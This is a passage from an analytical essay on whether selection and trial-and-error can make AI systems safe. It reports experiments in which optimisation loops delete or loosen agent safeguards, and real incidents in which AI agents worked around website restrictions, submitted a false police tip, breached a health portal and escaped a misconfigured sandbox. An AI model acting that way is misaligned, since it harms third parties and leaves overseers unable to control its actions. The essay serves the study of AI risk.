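| It solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 48% | 36% |
| It also causes no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 40% | 41% |
| It solves more tasks and passes a harm test of 120 runs | 0 of 6 | 21% | 44% |
| It solves more tasks and stays safe without any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% | 37% |
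| Its gain in tasks solved is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 0.4% | 39% |

None of the third rule's six harnesses looked unsafe with the original model, but losing one more safeguard could make five of them unsafe. The weaker model did not follow the remaining safeguards reliably. Two stronger models caused much less trouble, so the main danger is moving a harness to a cheaper, weaker model without testing it again.

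The last rule worked well here because the safeguards cost almost nothing in lost tasks, and a strict statistical test rejects most deletions that only seem to help. It can fail when a safeguard really does slow the agent down. Let g be the average gain from deleting the safeguard, n the number of tasks in the batch and σ the spread of the differences between the old and new versions. At the usual 5 per cent level, the chance that the loop accepts the deletion is roughly

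Φ(g√n/σ − 1.645)

With g at 0.1 and σ at 0.5, that chance is 23 per cent for a batch of 20 tasks, 35 per cent for 40 and 71 per cent for 120. A larger batch therefore makes the loop better at finding safeguards to remove, even though it usually makes a test more trustworthy. This happened in the second setting that So and colleagues studied, where an agent cleaned up files and could delete some that were still in use. When the most important safeguard reduced task success by 15 percentage points, all six harnesses kept their protection with batches of 20 tasks and lost it with batches of 40.

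People set the criterion in every one of these loops, and their mistake was to score completed tasks but not safety. Soybean breeders seem to have similarly weakened the plant's control over idle bacteria by selecting only for yield. The experiment cannot show how common the problem is, because the researchers proposed the deletions in 393 of their 411 loops. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the harness freely. It rarely deleted safeguards outright, but it loosened the checks inside them, and the rewritten safeguards on their own let through 19 percentage points more harm than the originals.

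So and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing optimizer, three times. Every final harness kept the rules about login details word for word, but two of the harnesses had turned the notes into an instruction to log in with the stored details whenever needed. The original model still obeyed the rules, but the weaker one misused the details in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other. Three optimizer runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they suggest that keeping a safeguard's wording intact may not preserve its effect.

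### When an old score no longer applies

A self-improving system can also keep a dangerous variant because the variant did well in the past. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models make small programs cheaper to run. Each program had to check that a user had permission for an action before carrying it out. A program can save money by remembering the answer and checking again only when the user's access token changes, and this shortcut passed every test at the time.

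The researchers then changed the conditions so that permission could disappear further up the chain without any change in the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 now did things they were not allowed to do. The slow original programs, which checked every time, remained correct. As with the old insect genera of the end-Permian, the optimised programs' good record under earlier conditions was little guide to how they would do under new ones.

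How the system chose among its stored programs determined whether the unsafe ones stayed in use. Zhang and colleagues followed 48 histories in which an archive kept each program with its scores. When the system relied on the old scores, it kept choosing unsafe programs in 22 histories, although each of those archives also contained a correct program. When it ran the new tests on every archived program, it chose correct programs in all 48. After the system had refreshed its scores and continued to evolve, further tests that the editing models had not been given still found three unsafe programs, so the new tests were also incomplete.

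Detecting a fault was not always enough either. In some runs, the current program and both proposed replacements failed the tests. The rule was to keep the current program unless something better passed, so the unsafe program stayed in use. Returning to the original program made the system safe every time. A species cannot return to an ancestor that coped better, so selection among AI systems could be much safer than evolution in this respect, provided someone keeps the original program and writes a rule for returning to it.

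### Where selection has rewarded safety

Markets can favour safety too. *The Selfish Machine* cites aviation, where passengers care a great deal about avoiding crashes and airlines compete partly on safety records. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over several decades, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

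These are strong counterexamples to the view that competition always makes technology more dangerous, but they are weaker support for premise 5, because both industries are strictly regulated and investigators usually find out why an aircraft crashed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while a general-purpose AI system can fail in many more ways, and its developers understand much less about how it works.

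There are signs of a similar pressure in AI. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and that competition to release new models gives companies a reason to build better alignment tools. This is plausible, since customers want assistants that do as they ask. Developers set the selection criterion through their tests, and customers add to it through their choices. But a better score shows a safer model only to the extent that the tests measure what matters, and Ofria's organisms also did well on his test for a while.

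Experiments on self-improving agents give more direct evidence, because researchers could add safety to the selection criterion without changing anything else. In the main study by Zhang and colleagues, systems that ran every test before putting a program into use ended with fully correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43 per cent, not counting the cost of the tests. When So and colleagues stopped the loop from editing any safety text, four freely rewritten harnesses kept all their safeguards and solved more tasks than harnesses from their other free-rewriting loops.

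Safety sometimes reduced task success more. In the file-cleaning setting, requiring a harness to stay safe without any one safeguard kept all six loops safe but lowered task success by 35 percentage points. A loss that large would tempt a company to drop the rule once a competitor had done so. Protecting only the most important safeguard, an instruction to ask a file's owner before deleting it, also kept all six loops safe and lowered task success by only 5 points. The researchers could choose that safeguard because they had already measured the harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards.

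## What evolution can lose and what AI deployers can accept

Researchers can delete an experimental agent that has lost a safeguard and start again without harming anyone outside the laboratory. A deployer, the person or organisation that uses an AI system and answers for what it does, could harm customers and bystanders. Premise 6 is that the losses on the way to safe AI are acceptable. Whether they are acceptable depends on how many there are, but also on whether they happen together, whether anyone can recover from them, and who bears them.

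### Many trials

Suppose that 1,000 lineages each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving a crisis, and that their fates are independent. The chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%

About 990 of the lineages die out, but life goes on. Now suppose that a company deploys 1,000 AI agents, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through the year without a serious failure. The chance that none of them fails is

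0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

Life will almost certainly continue, because only one of the 1,000 lineages has to survive. The company will probably have a serious failure, even though each agent is far more reliable than each lineage, because all 1,000 agents have to avoid one. For a 99 per cent chance of a year without a serious failure, each agent's yearly chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 100 million if there were a million agents.

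A defender of premise 6 can object that nobody demands a perfect record. Hospitals, banks and airlines all make mistakes, apologise, pay compensation and carry on. The objection is fair for most failures, so the second calculation matters mainly for failures that a deployer cannot accept even once.

### When every copy fails at once

Both calculations assume failures are independent. But copies of an AI model share their faults, so one flaw can make many of them fail at the same time, which engineers call correlated failure. Suppose the 1,000 agents are identical, and each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something triggers a shared flaw and they all fail. The average is still one failure per year.

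| | Independent faults | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance of ten such years in a row | 1 in 22,000 | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Most likely number when any fail | 1 | 1,000 |

The shared flaw gives the company a much better record until something triggers it. After ten years without a failure, the company might reasonably conclude that its agents were very safe, although a clean decade was almost certain even with the flaw. Once the flaw is triggered, there may be no working agents left to take over.

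Ordinary software already fails like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand.

Shared flaws also weaken backups. If an agent and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 tasks, and their failures are independent, both fail on the same task once in a million. But if 5 per cent of their failures have a common cause, both fail together about once in 20,000 tasks, or 50 times as often. A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may well share more than 5 per cent of its failures.

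Natural populations vary, so a single disease or drought seldom kills every member. Similarly, a market with many different agents would be less exposed to one flaw than a market with a single model. However, a market loses that variety if it replaces failed agents with copies of the most profitable ones, unless someone decides to keep it.

### Losses that end the trials

A gambler who has lost everything cannot play the next hand, however good the odds. Risk theorists call such a loss ruin. If an activity carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin each year, it has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500 years.

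Suppose 1,000 separate companies each run this risk. After a century, about 366 of them should be left, and the industry carries on. If humanity as a whole runs the same risk, there is a 37 per cent chance that everyone is still here and a 63 per cent chance that nobody is. Evolution has always been like the first case, because other lineages continued when one died out, but there is no second humanity to continue if we die out.

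Ruin isn't certain under a repeated risk that shrinks fast enough. If the chance of ruin is 1 per cent in the first year and halves each year, the chance of never being ruined is about 98 per cent. A defender of unguided selection could therefore argue that some early danger is worth accepting if it quickly makes AI safer. But ruin leaves nothing to select from, so selection can act only on smaller failures, and it helps only if those resemble the ruinous one closely enough.

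Whether a loss counts as ruin depends on who it stops from trying again. A fatal dose of medicine is ruin for the patient but not for the hospital, and a bankruptcy that ruins a developer may hardly affect the AI industry.

### What people accept from aircraft, reactors and factories

People accept some risk of death from technology, and regulators have put figures on it. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, sets lower permitted rates for failures with worse effects. A minor failure, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, may happen about once in 1,000 flight hours. The permitted rate falls a hundredfold at each of the next three levels of severity. The last level is catastrophic failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft. Each type of catastrophic failure should happen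 no more than about once in a billion flight hours. With narrow exceptions, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

The figure of one in a billion dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that an aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a limit of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. They assumed the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each. The FAA stresses that these figures are not goals for the accident rate, and that a calculated one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

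Nobody could establish such a rate by trial and error alone. For 95 per cent confidence that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, an airline would need about three billion hours without one. That is 1,000 aircraft flying nonstop for more than 340 years. Engineers instead work out how the parts could fail, how often, and whether one cause could disable several at once. In its guidance, the FAA warns that failures may not be independent in practice and asks for specific studies to check. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for a large AI model.

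The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) traces how the agency arrived at its benchmarks for reactor accidents. Damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, a benchmark the NRC uses to judge its regulations but does not impose as a licensing requirement. A large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of operation. Over 40 years, a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met both benchmarks would have about a one in three chance of damaging at least one core and about a 0.4 per cent chance of a large release. The NRC's approach may change, because it is now carrying out what its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* calls a "wholesale revision" of its regulations.

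In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee suggested giving deaths in rare, large accidents more weight than the same number of deaths spread over many smaller ones. It proposed a "risk aversion" coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. Used as an exponent, this makes an accident that kills 100 people count as 100^1.2, or about 251 deaths, while 100 accidents that kill one person each still count as 100. By this measure, a flaw shared by 1,000 AI agents is worse than 1,000 separate flaws, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

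*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets limits on an individual's yearly risk of death. The highest risk HSE considers tolerable is about 1 in 1,000 for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them for the benefit of society. It generally regards a risk below about 1 in a million as acceptable. Between those levels, whoever creates the risk has to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE says on its website that it still relies on this framework.

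HSE sets a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more at a major industrial site as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. This figure came from a dispute over industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk to people living nearby, and ministers judged it just tolerable after the operators had made improvements. HSE calls its limits guidelines and warns against applying them rigidly. It also says society rejects some hazards because the worst outcome is too extreme, however unlikely.

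A low average risk is not always enough for HSE either. In the late 1990s, gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Great Britain, a risk below the level that people often regard as acceptable. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because they were putting their tenants, many of them young, at much greater risk than everyone else. The forum author would accept a population that is 90 per cent "mice", but the same objection would apply if most of the bad answers went to the people least able to recognise them.

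### An awkward comparison

A one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year is within the usual range for a mammal species. HSE considers the same annual risk of death broadly acceptable. A defender of premise 6 could say that evolution already meets the British standard, and that calling its losses unacceptable is therefore an exaggeration.

The figures match, but they measure different things. If a species has a million members at any time, each living for one year, and lasts a million years, a trillion individuals die, but the extinction rate counts only one loss. HSE's figure is the added risk that one hazard poses to one person. The comparable figure in nature would be an individual animal's risk of death, which is often above 50 per cent before adulthood.

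The comparison is harder to dismiss when the species is our own. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction each year, each person would have the same yearly chance of dying that way. Anyone who looked only at individual risk would call it broadly acceptable.

The limit for large accidents gives a very different answer if the tolerable frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, which is one common way to extend such a limit. The limit allows an accident that kills 50 people once in 5,000 years, so it would allow one that kills eight billion once in 800 billion years. An extinction risk of one in a million a year would be about 800,000 times too high. HSE designed its limit for industrial sites and would probably not endorse extending it this far. Nobody could show that even the natural risk of human extinction is that low, so the extended limit is of little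 use as a general test. But the calculation shows how much we miss by considering only each individual's risk when everyone would die together.

The fossil record's figure of one chance in a million each year applies to species under natural conditions, and the record contains no figure for AI. A defender could say that a chance that low would be very good news about AI, and many people who worry about AI would agree.

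### Harm thresholds for AI

Lawmakers have begun to say which AI disasters they most want to prevent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of several listed things in the incident, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

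New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It doesn't set a single number of deaths as the limit for acceptable risk. Instead, developers who sign it must define measurable levels of risk in advance, explain which they would accept, and leave a margin for error.

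Developers have also set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and also during development if the capability is "Critical". OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute says in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that its own tests support the rating. GPT-6.2 Astra has still been released to the public, so reaching the highest threshold changes which safeguards a model needs but does not necessarily keep it off the market.

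The AI thresholds differ from the older ones in an important way.

| Where the limit applies | Harm | Highest accepted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US aircraft systems | Two or more deaths | 1 in a billion flight hours, for each type of failure |
| US reactors | Damaged core | 1 in 10,000 reactor-years |
| US reactors | Large radioactive release | 1 in a million reactor-years |
| British industrial sites | 50 or more deaths | 1 in 5,000 years |
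| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No figure |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No figure |

California and HSE chose almost the same size of disaster, but only HSE gave a frequency. There is a good reason to leave it out, since nobody knows how to estimate such a frequency for an AI model, and a made-up number could give false confidence. Nuclear power was once in a similar position. According to the NRC history, nobody had a method for quantifying the safety of the main type of US reactor until 1975, when many were already running. In 1987 the advisory committee admitted that analysts were still fundamentally unable to calculate precise risks, but concluded that the NRC and the industry would make better decisions with safety goals and rough estimates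 than without them, and the same is probably true of AI.

Neither law treats a disaster above its threshold as an acceptable way to find out which models are safe. Smaller harms are mostly left to ordinary law, which usually lets people sell imperfect products but holds them liable for at least some of the damage.

### How people reacted to real failures

On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

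Several Waymo cars had made the same mistake with closed freeways, and a fault in shared software, unlike one human driver's error, may be present in every car. Judged by average crash rates, the ban still looks like a mistake. Waymo's cars would have had about 18 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 100, and some passengers who could no longer take a Waymo on the freeway presumably travelled with a human driver instead. But that average covers all roads, so it is little help in judging how the cars handle a closed freeway. The ban was also limited, and Waymo's cars went on giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where they had not shown this fault.

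In a second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Australians who had never used OpenAI's products had not agreed to bear this risk, and their government could do nothing about the breach until it learned of it in September.

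*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. It says that in most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact to be minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, Claude submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, October 2026).

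None of these incidents came near the thresholds in the new laws, but a small failure can reveal how a system will behave when more is at stake. An agent that works around a restriction on a website might also work around one that protects a hospital's records. A regulator who stopped every technology after a harmless mistake would do a lot of damage. But a strong reaction to a near miss is reasonable if it is temporary and leads to an investigation, because people can then learn from the failure before anyone suffers a large loss.

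### Where trial and error is acceptable

The best defence of premise 6 is that many AI failures do almost no harm. Suppose a programmer has an AI system write 1,000 versions of a program in a sandbox, a closed computing environment with no access to anything outside it. If each version has a 1 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is again 99.996 per cent. The 990 or so that fail harm nobody, and the programmer can delete them, so a deployer can accept as high a failure rate in a sandbox as evolution does in nature.

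The programmer still has to recognise the versions that work. Suppose a test passes every good version but also 1 per cent of the bad ones. About 10 good versions and 10 bad ones pass, so half of the programs that reach users are faulty. A larger search produces more of both, and only a better test reduces the share that are faulty.

The sandbox also has to stay closed. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given them internet access. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. If one run in 1,000 leaks, a search that takes 10,000 runs will leak about ten times.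 Developers who rely on large numbers of trials therefore need more reliable containment than those who run only a few.

Staged release extends trial and error to real users by exposing a few of them first. Suppose a service has a million daily users, and a new version has a fault that seriously harms one user in 10,000. Releasing it to everyone would harm about 100 people on the first day. Releasing it to 1 per cent of users would harm about one, and the company would have a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one case that day. But if the fault harms only one user in a million, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. Starting small also does little to prevent harms that appear only after the trial ends, such as the pension advice that fails after twenty years.

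Trial and error is most reasonable when the worst possible result of a trial is small and somebody will notice it soon enough to stop the next trial. The developer must also be able to undo the damage, which usually means keeping a working older version and backups of whatever the new version can change. In trials on people, those who bear the losses should know about the risk and agree to it, or at least have a practical way to get compensation. The deployer should not run more copies than it could accept failing at the same time.

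Many uses of AI can meet these conditions, such as drafting text, searching for faster algorithms and playing games, because people can usually catch and reverse the errors. An agent that controls a power grid, or one that can copy itself to computers its developer does not control, cannot meet them at present. Most uses fall between these extremes, and a deployer can often make a use safer by limiting what the agent may do without approval.

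Natural barriers keep many of evolution's failures local. Software has few such barriers, so people have to build the sandbox, choose the first users, keep the old version and decide when to stop. Premise 6 is therefore easiest to defend where people have already put several deliberate controls in place.

### A proposal borrowed from immunity

In *R2AI*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose "safe-by-coevolution", a way to keep some of evolution's adaptability while avoiding its losses. They model it on the immune system, which gets better at fighting microbes by encountering them. They note that biological systems can tolerate the failure of individuals, but that advanced AI systems "cannot afford irreversible catastrophic errors". They therefore want to improve one lasting system rather than discard the unsafe versions and breed from the rest, as ordinary evolutionary methods would.

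The system has two defensive models. A fast one screens inputs and outputs for known dangers and passes difficult cases to a slower one, which reasons about the consequences and writes the answers. Both train in a "safety wind tunnel", a simulation in which an attacking model looks for weaknesses and a verifier decides whether the defences have failed. The attacker improves as the defenders do, and attacks seen in real use are added to the simulation. The defenders can therefore learn from simulated attacks in many cases where a body would have to learn by recovering from an infection.

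Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that safety can last. Let A(t) be the system after t upgrades, and M the set of systems that count as safe. They assume that some first system is in M, and that whenever A(t) is in M, A(t+1) is too. Every later system is then safe by induction.

The proof is valid, but nearly all the difficulty is in the second assumption, that every upgrade is safe. If each upgrade has a 99 per cent chance of keeping the system safe, the chance that 100 in a row will do so is only 37 per cent. Sun and colleagues also expect AI systems to meet dangers that exceed their current safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with this assumption. They therefore add a "reset-and-recover" step. When the system crosses a red line, it stops, and trusted older components help to rebuild a version that people can verify as safe.

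Resetting could make a large difference if it happens early enough. If 1 per cent of upgrades are unsafe and the verifier catches nine in ten of those before they do serious harm, the chance of getting through 100 upgrades without such harm rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. That might be very good for a system that drafts letters, but if an unsafe upgrade could cause a disaster, the chance of one is still about 10 per cent.

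The plan also relies partly on real users to reveal dangers that the simulation missed, so some users would encounter a new failure before the system had learned to prevent it. Sun and colleagues report no experiments with their framework, so we don't know how many failures the simulation would catch. Learning from the ones it misses could work well for errors that users can survive and developers can reverse. But restoring an older version of the software would not bring back a patient who has died or take back a weapon design that someone has already copied.
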